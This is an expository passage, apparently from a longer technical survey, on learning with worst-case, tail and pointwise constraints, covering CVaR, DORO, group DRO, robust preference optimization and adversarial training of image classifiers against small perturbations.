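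In power grid control, a method can do well on typical violations and badly on the worst one. *Learning Optimal Power Flow with Pointwise Constraints* (Owerko, Scaglione and Ribeiro, 2025) trained a neural network to choose generator outputs and voltages for a given pattern of electricity demand. It required the grid's physical limits to hold for every demand pattern, whereas earlier methods imposed them on average.

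Boero and colleagues compare the results on a test grid with 30 connection points. For each demand pattern in the test set, they take the largest violation as a percentage of the permitted range. With separate multipliers for each training example, this figure averaged 1.8% and was below 5.7% for 95% of the patterns. Two other multiplier schemes, from Owerko and colleagues, averaged 5.6% and 8.2%. But the worst violation was 19.9% with separate multipliers, compared with 6.7% and 13.5% for the other two schemes. An operator who cares about the typical hour would choose separate multipliers, but one who has to prevent a rare overload might prefer the scheme with the 6.7% maximum, despite its higher average.

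## Training on the hardest examples when some are outliers or belong to small groups

Constrained training shifts weight toward hard examples, where the model's loss is high. The extreme version minimizes only the largest loss in the training set, which is equivalent to finding the lowest loss limit that some model can meet on every example. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) argue in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* that this can work better on new inputs than minimizing the average loss, as long as the hard examples are informative.

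Their example is a face detector. It learns from typical photographs that a face is oval and has eyes, a nose and a mouth, but not whether all of these features are necessary. A watermelon can be oval and have marks that look like eyes. If images like this make up 1% of the data, the detector can get every one of them wrong and still have an average error of only 1%.

### How few rare examples can be enough

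Suppose a share λ of the training images are rare cases, and the developers want an error rate of at most ε on rare and typical images alike. They could collect so much data that the rare images would be a large enough training set on their own. This takes about VC(H)/(λε) images, where VC(H) is the VC dimension of the class of detectors. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler prove that a detector with no training errors may need far fewer. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number is

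VC(H)/ε + VC(H′)/(cλ)

H′ contains only the detectors that already do well on typical images. Every detector in H′ has an error rate on rare images that is either at most ε or above c. With λ = 1%, ε = 0.1% and c = 1/8, the first approach needs 100,000 × VC(H) images, while the theorem needs 1,000 × VC(H) + 800 × VC(H′).

For example, suppose typical images determine everything about the detector's rule except which of four features it must check. The right rule checks all four, and each rare image lacks exactly one. If each feature is the missing one in at least an eighth of rare images, 33 rare images will cover all four cases with a probability of at least 95%. When they do, a rule that gets all 33 right must check every feature, so it will also be right about every other rare image. If a rule gets even one wrong, it has skipped a feature and will fail on at least an eighth of rare images.

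Ordinary training is slow to remove the last few errors. At an error rate of 0.4%, about 77% of random batches of 64 images contain no misclassified image. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler instead draw half of the examples uniformly and half according to weights that grow with each example's loss. On about 246,000 training images, their network reached zero training errors in about 30 passes and had a test error of 0.14%. A network trained the ordinary way still misclassified some training images after 14,000 passes, and its test error was 0.35%.

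However, they had first discarded, from both the training and the test data, every image that a trained network of the same design got wrong. This would have removed most mislabeled images and any that the network couldn't learn. The experiment is good evidence for maximum-loss training only where every hard example is correctly labeled and learnable.

### One wrong label among 100

Suppose a model has to predict the same number for all 100 labels in a dataset. Ninety-nine of them are spread evenly from 19 to 21. The last should be 20, but someone typed 40. Minimizing the average squared error gives a prediction of 20.2. Minimizing the largest error gives 29.5, halfway between 19 and 40. That prediction is at least 8.5 away from every correct label.

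Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler accept that one outlier can make the maximum-loss solution meaningless. One of their two remedies is to train on a small random subset, hoping it contains some rare examples and no outliers. With 4,600 rare examples and one outlier, a random 1% of the data includes about 46 rare examples and has a 99% chance of avoiding the outlier. Ten outliers would require ten times as many rare examples for the same result, so this works only if outliers are much less common than rare examples.

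The other remedy excludes up to K examples, chosen during training. In the example above, setting K = 1 brings the prediction back to 20. But this would exclude the 40 even if it were correct. The best exclusions are hard to compute, so Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler suggest spreading a fixed total of slack across the examples instead, which is closely related to capping the multipliers.

### Between the average and the maximum

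In *Learning with Average Top-k Loss*, Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2017) minimize the mean of the k largest losses. This is the maximum loss when k = 1 and the average loss when k = N. When k = αN, it is CVaR at a tail share of α, measured on the training set. In the example with 100 labels, k = 10 gives a prediction of 21.2, because the prediction now depends on the nine lowest labels as well as the wrong one.

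Training does not have to sort the losses, because

mean of the k largest losses = minimum over t of [ t + (1/k) Σ max(0, loss(xᵢ) − t) ]

The best t is the k-th largest loss. It works like a loss limit, since only examples with losses above it affect the model. But t falls as the model improves, so there are always some examples left to work on, whereas training with a pointwise constraint can stop once every example meets the fixed limit c.

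CVaR is also the highest weighted average loss possible when no example can have more than 1/α times its normal weight. A larger α therefore limits the influence of any one example, much as a lower cap on the multipliers does.

Fan and colleagues also work out how small k can be in classification when even the best possible classifier makes some errors. If that classifier's error rate is 5%, k/N must be at least 5%, and with the hinge loss, a standard loss for classification, anything above 10% is enough. If k/N is too small, training can settle on the wrong decision rule even with unlimited data. The maximum loss uses k = 1, so for any fixed nonzero error rate, k/N falls below the minimum as the data grow.

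*Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning* (Hu, Wang and Lyu, 2022) describes losses that depend on the ranking of examples as more robust to outliers than other losses. However, their robustness depends on which ranks they use. The maximum uses only the largest individual loss and is the least robust of all.

### Why a small tail leaves little data

In a sample of N examples, only about αN determine a tail of share α. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that this limits how well any method can do. Mansouri starts with an ordinary learning problem and adds inputs on which every model has zero loss, until they make up a share 1 − α of the data. CVaR at α then equals the average loss on the original inputs, and a sample of N examples contains only about αN original inputs. Learning a tail from N examples can therefore be as hard as ordinary learning from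 αN.

For losses between 0 and B, the error in estimating CVaR is on the order of B/√(αN), and changing one example can move the estimate by up to B/(αN). With 1,000 examples and a tail of 1%, the estimate is the average of the ten largest losses. One wrong label can then shift it by up to B/10, compared with B/1,000 for the average over all examples.

Losses without an upper limit make this worse. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, prove that if the losses have finite variance, the guaranteed error shrinks like 1/(α√N), and that no method can improve on this rate in general. Keeping the same guarantee after halving the tail share α takes four times as much data, compared with twice as much for bounded losses. They also show that a single observation can change which model CVaR training selects, even when one model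 is clearly best for the true distribution.

These are worst-case results, and real tails can be easier to learn. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) reports experiments in which the upper bound on the gap between training and test CVaR grew as the tail became smaller, but the measured gap did not grow consistently.

### Discarding the highest losses before training on the tail

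CVaR training appeals to developers who want to protect small groups but don't know who belongs to them. If every group makes up at least a share α of the data, no group's average loss can exceed CVaR at α. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) found that CVaR training worked poorly on real data and traced much of the problem to outliers.

Zhai and colleagues first ran tests on COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict whether a person will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. CVaR training was less accurate than ERM, both on average and for the worst of four demographic groups, and its accuracy jumped up and down during training. They then trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 examples. CVaR training on the remaining data was accurate and stable.

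This alone does not show that wrong labels caused the problem, because the procedure also removes correctly labeled but difficult examples. Zhai and colleagues found more convincing evidence when they flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. ERM got only slightly worse, while CVaR training became much less accurate and unstable again.

Their method, DORO, repeats three steps:

1. Compute the losses on a batch of examples and discard the highest share ε of them.
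2. Compute CVaR at α on the rest.
3. Update the model to reduce it.

The discarded examples stay in the dataset and can affect later updates if their losses fall. With 100 labels, ε = 1% and α = 10%, DORO discards the label with value 40 and predicts 20.

Zhai and colleagues also tested the method on recognizing blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and toxic comments in CivilComments. The accuracy on the worst group in the test data was as follows.

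| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | DORO with CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

The differences on COMPAS are tiny, and on CivilComments the confidence intervals for CVaR and DORO overlap. On CelebA, both tail methods clearly beat ERM. DORO's worst-group accuracy there varied less during training than plain CVaR's, but about twice as much as ERM's.

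Both settings are hard to choose. On CelebA, the best ε was 0.5%, and discarding more eventually hurt the worst group. The best α for DORO was 25%, although the smallest group made up only about 0.8% of the data, possibly because the method computes the tail within each batch, and 0.8% of a batch of 128 is about one example. Zhai and colleagues also used group labels in the validation data to select their final models. They found selection very difficult without these labels, which is a serious limitation for a method meant for data whose groups are unknown.

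*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's algorithm has no convergence guarantee, and that its filter can fail even in the simple problem of estimating a mean from contaminated data. A more basic problem is that you can't tell from a high loss alone what caused it. If a rare kind of prompt makes up 0.3% of a safety dataset and ε is 0.5%, DORO may discard all of these prompts at every step.

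### Training on the worst group

Developers who know the groups can avoid this by averaging within each group, so that a few wrong labels matter less. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) minimize the highest average loss of any group, a method called group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Training multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows with the group's loss. This resembles constrained training with one multiplier per group.

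They used three datasets in which a misleading cue works for most examples:

- Waterbirds shows birds on artificial backgrounds, and most waterbirds appear over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.
- CelebA has few blond men, so a network can use gender to predict hair color. There are 1,387 of them among 162,770 training images.
- MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. Only 1,521 of 206,175 training examples contain such a word although the second sentence follows from the first.

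The table gives accuracy on the worst group. Strong regularization here means a penalty on large weights 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one. Early stopping means ending training after a few passes.

| Training | Dataset | ERM, training set | ERM, test set | Group DRO, training set | Group DRO, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
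| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| Strong regularization | Waterbirds | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Strong regularization | CelebA | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

Under group DRO with standard training, the CelebA network satisfied the constraint of classifying every training image correctly, but it misclassified most of the worst test group. With early stopping, it misclassified 15% of its worst training group but only 12% of the worst test group.

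If a network's loss is zero on every training example, the average loss of each group is zero too, so the network is already optimal for both ERM and group DRO. Changing the group weights has no effect, because they multiply losses of zero. Regularization and early stopping prevent a perfect fit, so some training errors remain. Under ERM, these errors fall in the small groups, where they hardly affect the average. Group DRO spreads them more evenly, but with early stopping it lowers average test accuracy by one to three percentage points.

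Even with strong regularization, training accuracy carried over less well to test data for small groups. On Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.04 for a group of 3,000, so training has to reach a lower loss on the smaller group. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

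Showing the network equal numbers of examples from each group was less reliable than group DRO. In a comparison with more extensive tuning, equal sampling came within about six points of group DRO on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI, its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4% and group DRO's 77.7%. Equal sampling fixes each group's weight, so it can't adjust when some groups are harder to fit than others.

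### Why different weights can lead to the same model

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about networks that fit every training example. It covers any method that trains on a weighted average of the losses, including methods that change the weights during training.

The proof is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared loss. Each gradient step adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters, and weighting the examples changes only those multiples. For example, suppose the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have labels 3 and 5. If all the parameters start at zero, the third stays there, so training can fit both labels only by reaching (3, 5, 0). Giving the second example 100 times as much weight makes the model fit it sooner, but the final model is the same.

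Zhai and colleagues extend this to very wide networks, provided that the weights on the training examples converge to positive values. Regularization helps only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. If the average training loss still falls below ε, the network's outputs differ from those of ERM by at most order √ε. For classification with linear models, all these methods also reach the same decision boundary.

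The theory assumes long training and networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models. Ordinary networks can depart from it. On Waterbirds, group DRO beat ERM by 17 points under standard training, although both fit every training image. The theory also assumes that training drives the losses to zero. With a loss limit above zero, constrained training can stop earlier, so the multipliers can affect the final model.

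Since the starting point and the training inputs determine the result, Zhai and colleagues suggest pretraining on large datasets or collecting more data. Another option is to change the loss, for instance by requiring larger margins for small groups.

### When the tail is worth fitting

Tail training is most likely to help if the labels are clean. Mislabeled examples tend to have high losses, so they are far more common in the tail than in the data as a whole. If 1% of examples are mislabeled and have the highest losses, they make up a fifth of a 5% tail and all of a 1% tail. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that averaging within known groups weakens this effect only if the groups are about equally noisy. If 30% of the labels in one group are random errors, its loss will stay high however good the model is. Group DRO will then keep increasing that group's weight,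 and the model may memorize the errors or do worse on the other groups.

The hard examples must also resemble future ones in a way the model can learn. The rare coding problems in the workflow experiment did, but the memorized faces in the age data apparently did not.

Finally, something has to stop the model from memorizing the hardest examples. A small model or strong regularization can do this, but neither separates useful examples from wrong ones. With noisy labels, a model of limited capacity may use that capacity to fit the noise, as apparently happened with CVaR training on COMPAS.

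### Evidence from preference tuning

Recent work on language models tests these conditions on inherently noisy data. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers train a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. People often disagree about which response is better, so some high losses reflect disagreement or mistakes.

One way to make DPO robust is to minimize the loss under the worst distribution close to the training data. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that this distribution concentrates on pairs with high losses, much as CVaR does. The survey warns that labels can be systematically wrong and that optimizing for the worst case can lower average quality. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) notes that the worst distribution may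 emphasize cases that never occur in practice, which slows improvement on cases that do occur.

Other methods protect against errors in the labels. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) considers the worst case only over a small range of preference probabilities for each pair, on the grounds that more data won't resolve human disagreement. *TPO* (2026) protects against errors in labels, prompts and groups together, and proves that its label protection stops the model from growing ever more confident. For example, if up to 10% of the probability may belong to the opposite label, the best confidence in the recorded preference is 90%, whereas ordinary DPO keeps pushing it toward 100%. This limits how closely the model fits a wrong label, but the model still learns from that label.

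The gains from such methods appear mainly where labels are bad. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) found that its method, which trains on rankings of several responses, helped most when the rankings were corrupted, especially at the top. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) flipped 30% of the labels in a set of 160,000 pairs and found that removing or downweighting the most influential pairs worked better than regularization alone. That experiment used 384 numerical features per pair instead of tuning a whole language model, so it is only indirect evidence about DPO in practice.

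Hard pairs can do harm even if their labels are right. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on half of the data and measured the loss of each pair in the other half. This avoids a weakness of DORO, which uses training losses that no longer reveal a wrong label once the model has memorized it. Dropping the pairs with the highest losses and training on the rest from easy to hard raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, by 9–16% compared with standard DPO.

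Wrong labels did not seem to be the main reason that training on the hardest pairs hurt performance. When Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, performance still dropped once training reached them, so most of those labels cannot have been wrong, though a sizable minority could have been. Model size had a clearer effect. The best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one, which suggests that many of the hard pairs were beyond the smaller model's ability.

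Limited capacity can therefore either help or hurt training on the hardest examples. Group DRO needed a network that could not memorize the small groups but could still learn what they had in common. Gao and colleagues' smaller models apparently could not usefully learn the hardest pairs, so giving those pairs extra weight would probably have made the results worse. But Gao and colleagues tested average helpfulness, and a model never trained on the hardest pairs could still fail more often on the rare prompts that resemble them.

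## Adversarial training: a constraint on every small change to every training image

The constraints so far have applied to the training inputs themselves. **Adversarial training** extends each constraint to a whole neighborhood. An image classifier f has to give training image xᵢ its correct label yᵢ, and keep giving it however someone alters the image within a fixed radius ε:

f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every change δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, and for every i = 1, …, N

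Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the image. The standard test uses CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 numbers each, and sets ε = 8/255. The numbers are brightness levels from 0 to 255, so an attacker may change every one by up to eight levels, which is usually hard to see. Ordinary networks can't withstand this. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists one that gets 94.78% of test images right, but 0% after an attacker has altered them.

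The network violates the constraint on a new image if at least one permitted change leads to a wrong label. The **robust error** is the probability of this, and robust accuracy is 100% minus the robust error.

Nobody can check every δ during training. Adversarial training therefore minimizes

(1/N) Σ max over δ of loss(xᵢ + δ)

and estimates each maximum with an attack. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD):

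1. Start from a random change within the radius.
2. Work out how the loss responds to each number in the image, and move each number a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Cut any change larger than ε back to ε, and repeat steps 2 and 3, typically ten times in all.

The network then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that with ten attack steps, each training step takes about nine times as much computation.

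### From the attacks tried to the whole neighborhood

A network that does well in adversarial training can fail later for two reasons. The attack may have missed a small change to a training image that breaks the constraint. Or the constraint may hold for every small change to the training images but not for every small change to new ones.

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes an extreme case of the first problem, known as catastrophic overfitting. A network trained against a weak one-step attack learns to withstand that attack, but a stronger attack still fools it on the same training images. Developers can detect this without new images by running the stronger attack on the training set.

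The same problem affects published test results. RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lists a lower figure when someone finds a better attack on a model. The listed accuracy of one model, MeanSparse, fell from 75.28% to 73.10% this way. Another model's fell from 71.28% to 64.20%, and a third's from 18.50% to 7.40%. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper limit on the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change.

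Testing random changes is a poor substitute for an attack. If a network classifies 1,000 random alterations of one image correctly, the rule of three limits the share it would misclassify to about 0.3%, but an attacker needs only one. For some networks, a proof can guarantee a robust accuracy close to the one measured under attack. One small network on the leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, compared with 32.64% measured under AutoAttack. That network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

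### From training images to new images

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) documented the second problem. On MNIST, adversarial training reached about 90% robust accuracy on test images, close to its accuracy on training images. On CIFAR-10, the network withstood the attack on essentially all training images, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%, so most of the failure was specific to the robust constraint.

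Schmidt and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simple classification problem. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input is

x = yθ + σ · noise

where θ is an unknown list of d numbers and the noise is an independent standard Gaussian for each number. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every entry of θ be +1 or −1, and let σ = ½ d^(1/4). The learner multiplies each of its n training inputs by its label and averages the results, which gives w = θ + (σ/√n) · noise. It then classifies a new input by the sign of w·x.

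A single training example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The score y(w·x) has a mean of about d and a standard deviation of about σ²√d = d/4. The mean is therefore about four standard deviations above zero for any large d, and the error rate is about 0.003%.

An attacker can shift each of the d numbers by ε in whichever direction lowers the score. The total reduction is ε Σ|wⱼ|. With few examples, w is mostly noise, so this is about 0.8 εdσ/√n. The attack succeeds on most inputs if the reduction exceeds the mean score d, which happens when

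n < 0.64 ε²σ² = 0.16 ε²√d

The number of training examples needed for robust accuracy therefore grows with the square root of the dimension. For inputs of a million numbers and ε = ½, the formula gives 40 examples, and a calculation without the approximation gives 48. A classifier trained on one example misclassifies practically every input under attack, and training on about 60 brings the robust error below 1%.

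The noise in a new input is unrelated to the errors in w, so their products mostly cancel. The attacker instead picks the sign of each change so that all the products add up. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier failed on its reversed training set for a similar reason.

A cleverer learning algorithm would not help much. Schmidt and colleagues prove this for every algorithm, using random Gaussian entries for θ:

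1. After n examples, the best estimate of θ has entries with a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)). The largest of the d entries is bigger by a factor of about √(2 ln d).
2. If even the largest entry is at most ε, an attacker may subtract the whole estimate from every positive input and add it to every negative one.
3. Given the training data, both classes then follow the same distribution, centered on zero. No classifier can tell them apart, so the robust error is at least about one half.

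This works for any n up to roughly ε²√d/ln d, which matches the other result except for the logarithm. The attacker makes the same change to every input in a class and doesn't need to see the classifier, so the same lower bound applies to a distribution shift of that size with no attacker.

How much extra data robustness requires depends on the distribution, however. Schmidt and colleagues also study inputs whose entries are all +1 or −1. Rounding each entry to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds first can be robust after training on one example. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST examples needed. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

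### When the learner has to leave the class

In ordinary classification, if a class of models has finite VC dimension, any model in the class that fits a large enough sample will rarely be wrong on new inputs. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows that this guarantee fails for robust error, even when the VC dimension is 1.

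The core of their example uses 3m images with neighborhoods that don't overlap, all with the correct label +1. Each classifier in the class outputs +1 everywhere except at one hidden point in each of exactly m neighborhoods, where it outputs −1. No two classifiers share a hidden point. The VC dimension is at most 1 because if one classifier outputs −1 on two inputs, no other classifier outputs −1 on just one of them.

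Now suppose that new images come from only 2m of the 3m, chosen so that one classifier in the class is robust on all of them. A learner sees m examples and picks a classifier that satisfies the robust constraint on every one. Its m flawed neighborhoods must therefore belong to images outside the sample. At least half of the images outside the sample can occur, but the learner cannot tell which. On average, then, at least m/2 of the 2m possible images have a flawed neighborhood, so the average robust error is at least 25%.

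Montasser and colleagues prove that any learning rule restricted to the class has a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. By combining such classes for every sample size m, they get a single class for which no sample size is enough. Satisfying the robust constraint on every training image is then little evidence that it will hold on new images, although ordinary accuracy would carry over easily.

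Always answering +1 would be perfectly robust here, but that classifier isn't in the class. Learning theorists call a rule **proper** if it must return a member of the class and **improper** if it may return something else. Montasser and colleagues prove that an improper rule can robustly learn every class with a finite VC dimension. Their rule trains many classifiers on small subsets of the data and takes a majority vote that is right for every permitted change to every training image. A few training examples determine the vote, so the sample compression argument gives a guarantee on new images. In the worst case, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the VC dimension, but for linear classifiers it grows only about quadratically.

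It's unclear how much this matters for neural networks. A vote among several networks is itself a larger network, so whether the rule counts as improper depends on how one defines the class. But the result rules out a general proof that fitting the robust constraint within a simple class is enough.

### A task where computation is the obstacle

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) argues that a shortage of data is probably not the main obstacle to robustness. If a finite list of classifiers contains a robust one for every distribution that might occur, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list. Trying every classifier on the list could still take exponential time.

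They construct a task in which this difficulty appears unavoidable. A simple linear classifier that is not robust can be learned quickly, and a moderate number of examples is enough, in principle, to identify a robust one. However, any algorithm that learns through statistical queries needs exponentially many queries to find a robust classifier. Such an algorithm uses only averages over the distribution, accurate to within a small error, and never individual examples. Most standard learning methods fit this description, including gradient descent, but nearest-neighbor classifiers do not.

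Bubeck and colleagues constructed their task for the proof, and nobody has shown that the result holds for photographs. On CIFAR-10, training finds networks that withstand attacks on the training images but fail on new ones. A computational barrier could still explain why training finds these networks rather than ones that would withstand attacks on both.

### Robust overfitting

Longer adversarial training can make the robust constraint hold on more training images but on fewer new ones. Rice and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes and reduced the learning rate, the size of each training step, after passes 100 and 150. Shortly after the first reduction, the robust error on test images dropped to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust error on training images kept falling. They call this **robust overfitting**.

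They found it on four image collections. The columns for ordinary error show the same two networks on unaltered test images.

| Dataset | Robust error, best point in training | Robust error, end of training | Ordinary error, best robust point | Ordinary error, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
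| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet (ε = 4/255) | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On the first three datasets, the ordinary error fell slightly as the robust error rose, so a developer who watched only accuracy on unaltered images would have kept training. Watching the training set wouldn't have helped either, because the attack stayed the same and the network withstood it on more and more training images.

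The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images, measured a smaller network's robust error on them during training, and kept the version with the lowest error. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the version that did best on the test set itself.

Early stopping also accounts for much of the progress that other researchers had attributed to new algorithms. TRADES, a method that balances losses on altered and unaltered images, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, then considered a large improvement. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust error rose to 50.6%. They also ran plain PGD training with early stopping and got 42.3%, using the same architecture and test attack as the published result, but for this comparison they used the test set to decide when to stop.

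Other standard remedies for overfitting worked less well than early stopping. Penalties on large weights and two ways of modifying the training images left the smaller network with a final robust error between 48.8% and 55.2%. Larger networks had a lower robust error but still overfitted. Combining early stopping with 500,000 additional images labeled by an ordinary classifier reduced the robust error to 40.2%, the only clear improvement on early stopping alone.

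### Generated images and larger networks

If robust overfitting comes from a shortage of data, enough new images should remove it. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) tested this with 20 million artificial CIFAR-10 images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Without these images, the best network appeared after fewer than 90 of 400 passes, but with them it appeared at the end, and stopping early made little difference.

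*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of generated images while keeping the network and length of training fixed. With only real images, robust accuracy under PGD was 56.9% and clean accuracy, on unaltered images, was 77.2%. With 90% generated images, these rose to 73.8% and 94.4%. More data improved both, even though the generated images were imitations of the 50,000 real ones.

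There are also theoretical reasons to expect larger networks to help. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) describe a result that the number of parameters needed for a robust fit grows as the permitted sensitivity to changes in the input shrinks. Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effects of scale directly. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula for the loss on test images:

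loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. E and B also depend on how realistic the generated images are. The formula suggested that earlier researchers had used networks too large for the amount of data. With a better balance, more computing power and 300 million generated images, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% robust accuracy.

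The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255.

| Network | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (RobustBench) | – | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Rice and colleagues, early stopping | 2020 | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
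| Wu and colleagues | 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The best published results are therefore close to 75%. For about one new image in four, an attacker can still find a permitted change that makes the network answer wrongly, while it gets only about one unaltered image in 24 wrong.

Robust models still lose some accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 classifies 99.5% of images correctly, 3.7 percentage points more than the network by Wu and colleagues. Bunzel matched 96 of the robust CIFAR-10 models tested with this kind of attack to ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, and the average gap was 7.6 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, the average gap was 17.5 points.

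Scale alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. More efficient training methods could reduce the computation needed, but the constraint itself may be part of the reason accuracy levels off.

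To investigate this, three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered test images that fooled the best network. They judged 727 to be invalid, meaning the alteration had removed the original object or made it look like something else. Assuming people would get all the other altered images right, their average accuracy was 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

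The study was small, and its participants knew the research. But it suggests that the constraint sometimes requires a wrong answer, because a change within a radius of 8/255 can turn a picture of a horse into a picture of something else. A network that satisfied the constraint on those images would be less accurate, as judged by people. The age photographs with conflicting labels posed a similar problem.

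### Adversarial training as constrained learning

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, connect adversarial training to the multipliers used for pointwise constraints. They give each image a ceiling t(xᵢ) on its loss:

minimize the average of t(xᵢ) subject to loss(xᵢ + δ) ≤ t(xᵢ) for every permitted δ

The problem is called semi-infinite because a finite number of parameters must satisfy infinitely many constraints. Each change δ to each image has its own multiplier. Raising an image's ceiling by one unit adds one unit to its term in the objective and relaxes all its constraints by one unit. At the optimum these effects balance, so the multipliers for one image must add to one. They therefore form a probability distribution over changes, and the worst-case loss is the highest average loss that any such distribution can produce.

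PGD puts all the weight on the one change it finds. Robey and colleagues instead draw changes at random, favoring those with high losses. They also limit the average loss on unaltered images and give this limit its own multiplier. Training adjusts that multiplier automatically, whereas TRADES uses a fixed weight to balance clean and robust accuracy.

This also shows why random sampling alone is not enough for the full constraint, since the worst changes may occupy such a small part of the neighborhood that a random draw almost never finds one. The one-parameter problem had the same difficulty at x = 0.

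### Requiring robustness to most changes

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon, Pappas and Hassani propose a weaker constraint. They choose a distribution over changes, such as the uniform distribution within the radius, and require

P(loss(x + δ) ≤ c) ≥ 1 − ρ

for each image x. The probability here is over changes to one image, not over images. With ρ = 1%, the network may fail on 1% of the changes to an image and still satisfy the constraint there. A very small ρ comes close to requiring robustness to every change.

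Training can enforce this by limiting the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst share ρ of changes. If that average is at most c, the loss exceeds c on no more than a share ρ of changes. Developers can estimate the average from random changes, so they don't need to run an attack at every step.

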